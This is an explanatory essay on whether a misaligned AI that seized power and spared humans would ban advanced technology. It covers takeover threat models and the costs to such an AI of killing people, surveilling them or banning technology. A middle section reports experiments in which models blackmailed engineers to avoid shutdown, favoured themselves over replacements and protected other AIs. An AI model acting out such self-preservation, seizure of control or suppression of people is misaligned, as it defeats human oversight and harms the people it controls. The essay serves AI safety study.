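# Would an AI that spared humanity forbid it advanced technology, and would medicine stop too?

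## The scenario: a misaligned AI takes control and lets people live

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take control of the world from people. Some writers on AI safety expect that everyone would die, while others give humanity a substantial chance of surviving. Survivors who had built one powerful AI could build another, so the AI in charge would have a reason to forbid them computers, AI research or any other technology that might threaten it. Medical research would lose any tools covered by such a ban.

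A *misaligned AI* is an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, in ways that matter to people. It need not be malicious. A shopping assistant that pursues high satisfaction scores when its makers wanted satisfied customers is misaligned in a small way. A *dominant AI* is an AI, or a coalition of AIs, that holds effectively all power and that humans cannot overrule. A *rival AI* is a later AI with different goals, built by humans, that could take power or resources from the dominant one. *Spared humans* are the people left alive after a misaligned AI has taken control, and the *technological ceiling* is the highest level of technology the dominant AI lets them build or use. The ceiling could be too low to allow an electronics industry, or so high that most people would never reach it.

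The usual explanation for why an AI would seek power is that power is an *instrumental goal*, one that helps with almost any other goal. Holden Karnofsky explained this plainly in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. In Karnofsky's sense, an AI can have an "aim" without having feelings. It only has to calculate and select plans that lead to a particular state of the world, much as the chess computer Deep Blue selected moves that led towards checkmate. Whatever the aim, a system that someone switches off or rewrites will probably fail to achieve it, and a system that controls the world has more ways to succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that shutdown would thwart almost any aim a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might have. The argument is not a proof. Karnofsky grants that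 some unintended aims would not push an AI towards power, and he finds this part of the case less convincing than the rest. Much of that doubt disappears if an AI has already seized control, because the reasons for taking power are also reasons for keeping it.

Keeping power does not require killing everyone. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs merely "contain" people so that they cannot interfere.

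### Whether anyone would survive

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. Greenblatt guesses that about 50% of the people then alive would die in expectation (averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. "Death" here includes changing people without their consent so drastically that they would think it as bad as dying. "Extinction" means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's estimates.

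Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion that boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for material, but expects the AI to have some motive. Training might leave it with a little concern for people. Other powerful beings who care about human survival might also give the AI an incentive to keep people alive. These could be aliens it meets later or distant parties with whom it bargains "acausally", meaning that each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do, with no contact between them. A very small motive could be enough, because keeping people alive would take very little of an expanding AI's resources.

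Greenblatt puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people at perhaps 85%, and the chance that a small motive would fail to save them at around 20%. It might fail because the AI is in a hurry, because several AIs are locked in an industrial race, or because the AI never acts on such a low priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. The odds improve slightly because Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of those obstacles.

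| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, extinction included; about 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| An AI with an active motive to kill people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

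Together these give the 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average and about two thirds survive the takeover. Those deaths add roughly 25 percentage points, which brings expected deaths to about half the population.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had given a similar estimate in 2023, writing that an AI takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of involving billions of deaths. He argued that advanced AIs will probably have messy preferences, and that there are many plausible ways for such an AI to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He expected deaths to come mostly from wars between AIs and from weak AIs that could not make themselves safe by gentler means. If he is right, people are most likely to survive under a very strong AI, which would also be best able to enforce a limit on technology.

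Christiano was replying to Nate Soares, whose post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) sets out the opposing view. Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI would harvest the biosphere's usable energy as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. If it enclosed the sun in energy collectors, Earth would freeze even without an attack. Soares adds that the AI would also have a reason to kill people because, if left alone, they might build a second superintelligence.

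Greenblatt largely accepts the claim about indifference, but he and Soares disagree about whether an AI would be indifferent. Soares holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving alignment entirely. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeat the conclusion in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", though they do not claim complete certainty. Their reason, given on a companion page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, is that an AI might pick up a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", but its other preferences would distort it, and most ways of satisfying it would not leave free people getting what they want.

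An AI might not spare humanity even if doing so took very little of its resources. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares the request for sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault can easily afford it but will still say no.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI that values humans slightly might still spend everything on things it values more, just as a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that this describes a slight preference, whereas the notes concern a willingness to give up a small amount of resources regardless of what else they could achieve. People often have motives of that second kind,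 and Greenblatt doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no such scruple. The estimate of survival therefore depends on which kind of motive training would leave the AI with, and neither Greenblatt nor the commenter had an experiment that could settle that.

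Some arguments for human survival rely on the AI's self-interest rather than its kindness. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It starts with humans who can credibly punish the AI, then gradually weakens their position. First the AI becomes too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce. Then it has no rivals, and in the bleakest case it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. A dominant AI belongs near the bleak end of that range, so its self-interest would give spared humans less protection than it would give people who still had some leverage.

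Soares and Yudkowsky make a strong case that survival would take a particular kind of luck. Their case that the chance of such luck is negligible is weaker, because it relies on confident claims about the motives of minds that nobody has yet examined. Someone who gave equal weight to Greenblatt's figures and to certain extinction would still put the chance that some people survive above one in three.

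### What kinds of life count as survival

Those people might live in very different ways. An Effective Altruism Forum poll, *quick polls on agi doom* (December 2025), ranked possible outcomes from worst to best and asked readers for the mildest one they would still call doom. In one of the worst, an AI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever. In a slightly better one, a thousand people survive the overheating of the Earth in a bunker, and their descendants repopulate it. In a much better one, the AI takes control without bloodshed and runs a surveillance state that blocks competing AIs and human expansion into space, while human welfare rises rapidly. In the next outcome up, it blocks the same two things less intrusively.

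About 80% of the 21 respondents did not regard the loss of control as doom. A group of volunteers this small shows only how some people use the word "doom". The scenarios are more useful, since both bloodless takeovers combine a limit on technology with rising welfare. One commenter thought the intermediate scenarios were unstable, arguing that people who are powerless, worthless and in the way tend to end up dead.

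The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI, including two related to this scenario. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises them for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology. In the "gatekeeper" scenario, people create a superintelligence whose goal is to prevent anyone from creating another one and otherwise to interfere as little as possible. Helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence are everywhere, and human-machine cyborgs exist, but technological progress is "forever stymied". In the "zookeeper" scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

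The gatekeeper is the closer match to a technological ceiling. However, its makers gave it the job of blocking rivals, whereas a misaligned AI would block them only if that served some other goal. Tegmark's scenario also shows that a permanent ceiling can be high, since the inhabitants own technology well beyond that of 2017 even though their progress has stopped.

Other writers imagine almost unlimited comfort. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) predicts that humanity will probably lose power for good but still enjoy whatever quality of life fairly modest resources allow. It argues that a technologically mature AI would be short of matter and computing power but not know-how, so it would have no reason to withhold good infrastructure. People would, however, lose their share of the wider universe. In the discussion beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares mentions a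 much harsher version, in which humanity survives but is "shackled forever to a low tech level", and gives it a low probability.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe stranger forms of survival, which they say are not predictions. An AI might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, edit humans to suit its own taste, or digitise everybody's brain and abandon the copies in a simulation, where the first to master the environment become permanent dictators.

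Being spared may also be temporary. In one story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a group of AIs built to run companies wins a world war with the help of human loyalists. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives, and many fall in love with the AI systems that placate them. Meanwhile, the AIs build a robot economy that doesn't need people. Nobody notices, because humans no longer have the power to investigate security matters. The AIs then harvest the biosphere, including people, for materials and fuel.

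In a comment under Soares's 2023 post, Greenblatt put the odds at roughly 50% that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99% of people, and later revised them downwards. Greenblatt did not count it as killing if the AI let everyone live a normal human lifespan but failed to grant immortality or to continue human civilisation afterwards. By that definition, someone who dies of heart disease at eighty has survived the takeover, even if the AI could have prevented the death or forbade research that might have prevented it. The estimate therefore leaves open how long survivors would live and what they would die of.

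Much of that depends on whether a dominant AI that let people live would limit how advanced their technology could become, and whether such a limit would stop human progress against disease and ageing.

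## Why a dominant AI would fear an AI built by humans

The main argument for expecting a limit on human technology began as an argument for expecting extinction. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares offers it as an extra reason for an indifferent AI to kill everyone. The argument has four premises:

1. Humans have built one superintelligence.
2. Humans could build another if nobody stopped them.
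3. The second superintelligence could be a problem for the first, even if humans alone could not.
4. Killing people is easier than making all the AI's infrastructure safe against whatever they build next, and easier than catching every attempt to build it.

Only the fourth premise, which concerns what killing everyone would require, is specific to killing. The other three give the AI a reason to take away people's ability to build a rival, and banning the necessary technology might do that too. A commenter on the post suggested that the AI would find it easier to destroy human technology than to kill everybody, since eight billion people without that technology would be unlikely to build a rival superintelligence any time soon. The commenter added that most people might die anyway because they depend on global supply chains.

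The first premise is part of the scenario. The second holds only if spared humans keep, or can rebuild, a good deal of modern industry. The people who built the first superintelligence had chip factories, power stations and a world economy behind them, and spared humans might have little of that. The argument depends most on the third premise, which Soares states cautiously, saying that the next superintelligence "could in principle be a problem". To be a problem in practice, it would need goals that conflict with the dominant AI's and enough power to act on them.

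### Conflicting goals

People living under a misaligned AI might well want a new AI to free them. If they managed to give it that goal, it would try to take power from the dominant AI. If they failed, as the makers of the first AI had, the new AI would have some other goal, which would be very unlikely to match the dominant AI's.

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI might not trust even a successor it had designed itself. When Salib writes that an AI "fears" something, he means that a system capable of complex plans will act as if it feared whatever threatens its goals.

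Salib gives the example of an AI that people reward for making paper clips. During training it makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value the bending rather than the paper clips. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* and have observed it in simple systems. One AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

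Suppose the paper-clip AI trains a more capable successor using the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is quicker than bending them, and comes to value casting. It does better on the reward, but the first AI now has a powerful competitor for metal. The first AI cannot simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters and nobody knows how to read it. Even an exact copy could become a competitor if the goal is to maximise the metal that *this* AI bends, because the copy would want the metal for itself.

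Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger of a more capable AI before they can make one safe. Most people can follow the argument that such an AI might be dangerous, far fewer can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If the same order of difficulty holds for machines, an AI of roughly human ability would put off improving itself until it could make the improved version safe.

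An AI that distrusted its own successor would have more reason to distrust one built in secret by people who wanted to be rid of it. A dominant AI might eventually solve alignment and improve itself safely, but that would not make a human-built AI any friendlier to it. Salib also mentions that an AI might obstruct human research simply because people stop running old models once they have better ones. That motive would disappear after a takeover, because humans could then replace the dominant AI only by force.

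### Experiments on models facing replacement

Today's models sometimes act to avoid being replaced, at least in tests. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a case study of what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers placed models from many developers in fictional situations where an unethical act would help them reach a goal or escape shutdown. In the best-known scenario, models blackmailed engineers who were about to shut them down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation, meaning it never resorted to blackmail.

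In the extended version of that post, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned, mostly from science fiction, about how AIs behave. In one of the scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on new stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Because this training changed the behaviour so much, the behaviour is only weak evidence that the model had worked out for itself why survival serves its goals.

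The perfect scores are weak evidence too. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in close to none of the tests, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic accepts that its checks cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own initiative. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models from six developers still sometimes act against their operators in other simulations. In any case, if an AI had seized the world, its safety training would have failed, so good results from well-trained models reveal little about it.

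Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a less dramatic test. They gave 23 models the same 1,000 decisions about software upgrades. Each model made every decision twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed replacement. The performance figures were identical both times, and the replacement was always slightly better on average, by up to five percentage points.

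The researchers' *self-preservation rate* is the share of decisions in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system, but recommends the upgrade when it plays the new one. A model that judged only by the figures would score zero. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that answers without extended reasoning, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%. Models defending their position often invented switching costs, then dismissed them as negligible when playing the replacement. They did this most when the replacement was less than two points better.

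Rates also fell when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the same model and rose when they described it as a competitor, which is what a human-built rival would be. This fits the idea that AIs guard against rivals in particular, but a model might simply be arguing for whichever role it has been given. Extra reasoning also reduced the bias. One Qwen3 model scored 76.6% in its ordinary version and 33.2% in the version trained to reason at length. If the models were calculating how to survive, we would expect more reasoning to raise the rate.

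Models also do not always treat other AIs as rivals. The models tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* acted to protect other AIs from shutdown, although nobody had given them that goal.

All these experiments concern models that people can switch off, and most of the threats come from an operator. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* links the earlier blackmail and espionage results to such threats of replacement. A dominant AI would have no operator to blackmail and would be deciding what to do about a laboratory that might not exist yet. No experiment has tested anything similar, so the case that it would guard its position still depends on the theoretical argument that power helps with almost any goal.

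### Three factors in the threat

How much the AI would do about a possible rival depends on the size of the threat, which is the product of three probabilities:

*threat = chance that humans attempt to build a rival × chance that the attempt goes undetected until the rival is dangerous × chance that the rival then wins or extorts a share*

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last one includes extortion because a rival too weak to win might still be able to destroy enough to make a settlement worthwhile. The table works through two cases with invented numbers to show how the calculation behaves. Nobody has estimated the real values.

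| Factor (illustrative) | Soon after the takeover | Decades later |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attempt it | 90% | 90% |
| It goes undetected until dangerous | 20% | 20% |
| The rival wins or extorts a share | 10% | 1 in a million |
| **Threat** | **1.8%** | **about 1 in 5.6 million** |

Only the last factor changes between the columns, and it reduces the threat 100,000-fold. The later figure is small, but a successful rival might take almost everything the AI has. If it took all the AI's resources, a threat of 1 in 5.6 million would be equivalent to a certain loss of about 180 billionths of them.

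Paul Christiano, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. On these invented numbers, the danger from unrestricted humans would be 180 times even the top of that range. An AI might therefore spare people because keeping them alive takes almost none of its resources, but still consider it too dangerous to let them build whatever they liked.

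Christiano does not think the danger would stay that high. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion, with precautions that use much less than a trillionth of its resources. This is a good argument against the need to kill anyone, but not against a technological ceiling, which could be one of those precautions.

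The risk also accumulates over time. If the later threat in the table recurred every century, the total risk would reach about 0.18% over a million years. An AI with very long-range plans could ignore this risk only if the third factor kept shrinking.

### How the AI's lead changes the odds

One commenter on Soares's post argued that a competitor would stop being a serious threat once the first AI had seized all the available computing power, which it could do by taking everyone's AI chips and leaving the people alone. The commenter thought an AI would kill humanity *solely* for fear of a second AI in only a very narrow range of cases, and that the faster the first AI had grown, the less it would have to fear from a later one.

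Another commenter similarly argued that a superintelligence would be far better than humans at building the next superintelligence, so its main worry would be whether its own successors shared its goals. When told that an AI can have two problems at once, the commenter replied that human-built AIs would matter only if intelligence hit a limit not far above the human level. The dominant AI would then stop pulling ahead, and a later AI could catch up.

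A dominant AI could still lose even if it owned most of the hardware, since humans owned all of it before the takeover and lost. Another of Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes posts, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, describes two ways that could happen. An AI might be so much more intelligent than people that it could manipulate them and invent overpowering technology. Or AIs no cleverer than humans might win by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. A new AI in a basement would have neither, so it would have to rely on intelligence against an opponent that was itself superintelligent and had won power in much the same way.

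Another comment on the post summarises an argument based on the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain ran on about 20 watts. If software could match that efficiency, a million minds of his quality would need 20 megawatts, which would cost roughly $1,000 an hour. By the same arithmetic, a building with a 10-kilowatt supply could run 500 of them. They would be a formidable research group, but a dominant AI with equally efficient software and a single 20-megawatt data centre could run 2,000 times as many.

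The rival's best chance would therefore be much better software. A commenter who had worked with a model of AI progress described a run in which software became about 100 million times more efficient in about six months after AI took over all AI research. The commenter did not take that part of the model very seriously. If such gains are possible, a rival that found them could make up for a million-to-one hardware disadvantage, unless the dominant AI had already made them.

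If Salib is right, a dominant AI might put off improving itself for fear of what it might become, which would leave those gains for someone else to find. It could still add hardware, which Salib regards as relatively low-risk, but its lead in intelligence would stop growing. Such an AI would have the strongest reason to forbid human AI research, while one that had solved alignment and improved itself as far as physics allows would have much less to fear.

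Even very intelligent software needs time and materials. In the same comments, a sceptic of rapid AI growth listed what an AI needs besides intelligence, including energy, capital, raw materials, cooling and robots. The sceptic thought it nearly impossible to get round all these constraints within days. The other person in the exchange did not expect it to happen within days either, but guessed that an AI as capable as humans would become superintelligent in under six months. During such a period, a rival would have to hide its electricity use and purchases from a dominant AI that already had factories and sensors in place.

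So intelligence alone could close the gap early on, or against a dominant AI that had stalled, but success looks very unlikely against one that had been growing for years. This assumes the rival is stuck in a basement. The commenter who thought the threat would vanish assumed the dominant AI would confiscate every AI chip, which is already a limit on human technology. If people were free to build chip factories for a century, the newcomer might start in a large data centre. The dominant AI's own industry would presumably have grown faster, but part of its lead would come from holding people back.

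### When several AIs share power

A group of AIs might hold power together. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant argued that AIs could agree to divide up the universe and leave humans out of the negotiations, unless their preferences were diametrically opposed. Another answered that coordination is hard for anyone, and that AIs might find it no easier with each other than with people. A third put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80%, but expected them to combine against humans. This participant cited colonialism, in which European powers conquered much of the world while constantly fighting one another.

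Salib suggests why AIs might cooperate better than people. They might prove their intentions by showing each other their code, and an AI dealing with an exact copy of itself could partly infer the copy's plans. There might also be very few AIs at first, whereas a pause in human AI research would need the agreement of several dozen laboratories. A handful of AIs might agree to stop improving themselves, then sabotage human research to prevent anyone else from improving AI. Salib admits that such a pact could fail if humans kept producing new AIs, since each one would also have to agree.

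The members of a ruling coalition of AIs would share an interest in stopping humans from building a new AI, because it could claim part of what each of them held. They might therefore police humans jointly. But if the coalition watched its members' data centres more closely than it watched people, a member unhappy with its share could secretly give designs or chips to a human laboratory and gain an ally that the others had not agreed to. Colonial powers did something similar when they armed local allies against rival powers.

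Secret help of this kind would raise two of the three factors. The attempt would be harder to detect, because one of the AIs policing humans would be hiding it, and the new AI would have a superintelligence's backing. The commenter who doubted that humans could build a competitive AI made an exception for humans in close alliance with an existing superintelligence. A coalition could therefore have more to fear from human AI research than a single dominant AI would, even if its combined lead over humanity were just as large. Its members might also prefer a strict ban to a lenient one, because it is easier to confirm that people have no AI chips than to agree on what they are doing with them.

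## Killing, forbidding or watching: what each would cost the AI

A dominant AI that feared a human-built rival could kill everyone. It could instead keep all technology at a low level, including harmless technology. It could also allow most technology, watch people closely and stop only the projects that might lead to a rival. Or it could harden its own systems until no rival could damage them, then let people build whatever they liked.

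An AI that used its resources efficiently would compare what each measure saves with what it uses up. A measure pays when:

*risk removed × what the AI stands to lose > cost of the measure*

If a rival could take everything the AI has, a measure would be worthwhile under this rule only if it lowered the probability of that loss by more than the fraction of the AI's resources it used. Removing nearly all of the invented later threat from the previous section would justify using up to 180 billionths of everything the AI has. If a ban had already cut the threat to one in a billion, adding close surveillance could save at most another billionth, so it would have to use less than that.

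| Response | Main cost to the AI | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | Human labour, and any value the AI places on people | None from humans |
| Low ceiling on all technology | Whatever people would have produced with the forbidden tools | Secret workshops |
| Watch people and forbid only dangerous projects | Computing power, sensors and robots for the watchers | Projects that the watchers miss or misjudge |
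| Harden its systems and permit everything | Defences for every part of its infrastructure | A rival strong enough to break the defences |

A ban also requires surveillance, because an AI cannot enforce it without noticing when people break it. But a ban on advanced hardware mostly requires watching factories and power lines, whereas permitting most research requires the AI to understand what millions of researchers are doing.

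### Killing people or policing them

In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares calls killing people "much easier" than monitoring them, because clever people would be doing their best to defeat the monitoring.

In a comment under the post, Paul Christiano estimates that the AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by not sparing humanity. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to hold back its industry, which Christiano guesses would delay it by something closer to a month than a year. The energy it could get by burning the biosphere matters even less. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

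Christiano's worry about weak AIs could also apply after a takeover. In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that an AI that seized power without total dominance might improve its odds of keeping it by killing most people. Soares, however, told Christiano that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and attributed their disagreement to different views on how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. An AI that wins quickly and completely has less need to kill anyone for its own safety.

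Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work has influenced how leaders in the field picture advanced AI, answered the footnote. He wrote that several superintelligent police per person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies, let alone compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources. The police could also look after people and run their local infrastructure. They would be more copies of the secure AI and robots already used throughout the AI's society. Shulman added that the AI would also need few resources to avoid holding people at a low level of technology.

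The resources needed for policing matter even to an AI that has some wish to let people live. Suppose it values their survival at 10 billionths of its resources, and that killing them would free one billionth, the top of Christiano's range. If the only alternative were to leave people unrestricted, killing them would also remove the threat of 180 billionths. The AI would gain 181 billionths in total and lose only 10, so it would kill them. Now suppose a restriction that takes few resources reduces the threat to one billionth. Killing people would then gain the AI only two billionths, so it would spare them. Apart from Christiano's guess, these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a restriction on technology could be the reason a barely sympathetic AI lets people live.

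### Ten guardians for every person

Shulman's claim is easy to check. Suppose the AI assigns ten guardians to each of the world's 8.2 billion people, and each guardian draws 1 kilowatt:

*8.2 billion people × 10 guardians × 1,000 watts = 82 trillion watts, or 82 terawatts*

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the guardians would use roughly a fifth of a trillionth of its output. For an AI that had captured all of that output, this would be like humanity spending about $20 a year, in Christiano's comparison. Shulman's claim about a trillionth therefore holds even for a very large police force, provided the AI has spread through the solar system.

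Shulman's comparison with human bodies holds only if the machines become more efficient. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he says a human brain uses 20 watts and a whole body 100 watts. Ten 1-kilowatt guardians would use 100 times as much power as the person they watched. If AI hardware matched the brain's efficiency, five guardians could run on the power of one human body.

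Besides powering 82 billion guardians, the AI would have to trust them, and each would be clever enough to recognise a dangerous research project. Peter Salib argues that an AI might distrust its own successors. It could distrust guardians for the same reason, since any whose goals drifted could help the people they were supposed to stop. Shulman would presumably answer that a mature AI already relies on far more copies of itself for everything else, so if it could not trust the guardians, it would have a much bigger problem with the other copies. In the interview he estimates that Earth's sustainable energy supply could run about 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person, and ten guardians per person would be 0.02% of that.

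Soares's warning about subversion is more convincing when the guardians are few, when they are not much cleverer than people, or when a member of a ruling coalition is secretly helping the rebels. If "easier" means using fewer resources, the claim that killing is much easier than watching looks wrong for a single mature AI. Killing would still leave less risk, but the difference might be too small to outweigh even a faint preference for keeping people alive.

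### What an early AI could afford

The burden would be very different for an AI that had only just taken over. 82 terawatts is more than 20 times the world's current average electricity use of roughly 3.5 terawatts, and about eight times the energy that people use in all forms, which Shulman puts at around 10 terawatts.

Chips would be an even tighter limit. Shulman estimates that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in the early 2020s, performs about as much computation as a human brain. With one chip per guardian, the AI would need 82 billion chips. Making them would take 8,200 years at 10 million a year, a figure Shulman uses for illustration, and still 82 years at 100 times that rate.

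The AI could start with much less. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman said that existing smartphones contain enough cameras and microphones to monitor everyone. The computing power to understand the recordings would be scarce. One 1-kilowatt AI monitor for every 100 people would draw 82 gigawatts in total, a little over 2% of the world's electricity. The AI might do better to concentrate on specialists in chips and AI. Ten monitors for each of a million specialists would draw 10 gigawatts, or about 0.3% of the world's electricity.

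So an early AI would lack the resources to watch everyone closely, but it could watch the people most likely to build a rival. This weakens the argument that it would have to rely on a crude ban. However, an early AI would also be short of computing power, and a ban that confiscated every AI chip would give it the hardware its rivals needed. Unlike running a police force, this would bring in more resources than it used.

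The same shortage limits how far an early ban could go. A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everybody soon after a takeover might doom itself. Its data centres would depend on a power grid that people run and repair. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires people trained through long apprenticeships and one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. An AI could practise these skills before killing anyone, but the post argues that people would more easily notice it trying to make semiconductors than lying about its goals.

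This last obstacle would disappear once the AI had won, because it could then practise openly. A commenter on the post also complained that it overlooked obvious ways for an AI to reduce its dependence on people. Even so, while the AI needed human engineers, closing their factories would be nearly as self-defeating as killing them. It would have more reason to let the engineers keep making chips and forbid anyone else to use them. The AI could safely force everyone back to simple technology only once robots could do the engineers' jobs.

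How long this early phase lasts depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. 80,000 Hours suggests that an economy of machines might copy all its components every few months, since some complex living things reproduce in days. Shulman estimates that Earth could support an energy supply of perhaps 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches it. The lower figure is about 10,000 terawatts, or 1,000 times present energy use, which would take ten doublings to reach. That would take two and a half years if the AI's industry doubled every three months, or ten years if it doubled once a year.

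At that point 82 terawatts would be less than 1% of the supply. An AI that wanted people to survive could not use much more energy than that supply on Earth, because waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable, but it could move most of its computers into space. Shulman's growth rates are for an economy that people helped to build, and a takeover that wrecked the factories would set the AI back. Still, on his assumptions, the period in which close surveillance would take too much of the AI's energy would probably last years or decades rather than centuries.

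### Hardening everything and permitting everything

Soares has a better case that killing is easier than hardening. The resources needed for guardians depend on the number of people, while those needed for defences depend on how much there is to defend. If an AI that used the Sun's whole output devoted a millionth of it to protection against human-built rivals, that protection would use nearly five million times as much power as the 82 billion guardians.

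A mature AI might need those defences anyway, because it could face faulty copies of itself, other AIs or aliens. The same defences would work against people, so guarding against humanity would take almost no extra effort. This is plausible for a mature AI but a poor plan for an early one, which would have to spend the years when a rival would be most dangerous rebuilding systems that people had designed.

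Permitting everything would also let the danger grow, because a rival would no longer have to start small and in secret. People would also be using energy and materials that the AI wanted, especially if they expanded into space, so it would have a reason to limit human expansion even if it believed its defences were perfect. Hardening makes sense as a supplement to watching people or limiting their tools, because it would give the AI more time to deal with a project it had missed. It makes sense as a replacement for both only if the defences required no extra resources and people could never reduce the AI's lead.

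### Whether an early ban would last

Once close surveillance became affordable, the AI could lift a broad ban and stop only the dangerous projects. Whether it would do so depends on more than the price of the guardians. The ban would already be in place and would cost a mature AI almost nothing. To replace it, the AI would have to pay for the guardians and accept any additional risk that came with human technology. By the cost rule, it would do this only if:

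*value to the AI of letting people have the technology > cost of the guardians + extra risk × what the AI stands to lose*

If lifting the ban raised the risk by one in a billion, the AI would have to value people's access to technology at more than a billionth of everything it had. An AI that barely cared enough to keep people alive might not value their access that much. If the guardians were so reliable that the extra risk was only one in 100 trillion, the threshold would fall to about a fifth of a trillionth, nearly all of it for the resources the guardians would use. Shulman's claim that the AI could use few resources to avoid holding people to a low level of technology depends on guardians this reliable, and on the AI having some reason to do so.

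Greenblatt points out that people and organisations almost never do well at pursuing very small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when those priorities require few resources. Greenblatt thinks a vast industrial expansion might leave an AI better able to handle such priorities. But similar neglect could keep an old ban in force, even if the AI saw that a lighter rule would use almost no extra resources.

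Relaxing the ban would be easier if the AI could try it on a small scale. It could let one island have better computers, watch what people did with them and take them away if the experiment went badly. People would keep what they had learned, but knowing how to build a rival would be of little use without chips. A mature AI could risk many such trials, but an early one would have less room for mistakes, so a strict ban in the first years would not be good evidence that the AI meant it to be permanent.

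The case for relaxation would be much stronger if human technology earned the AI something.

### When the AI profits from human work

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), models an AI that places no value on human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc for making paper clips. In the version closest to a dominant AI, people cannot punish it or flee to a competitor. The AI can buy their zinc, take all of it or tax them.

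Taking everything brings the largest immediate gain, but people then have little reason to produce more. A tax brings in less at first and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson calls the AI's gain from taking everything *S*, its gain in each later period after doing so *s*, and its gain from the tax in each period *T*. A discount factor, *δ*, measures patience. If *δ* is 0.9, a gain in the next period is worth 90% of the same gain now. The AI prefers the tax when:

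*δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)*

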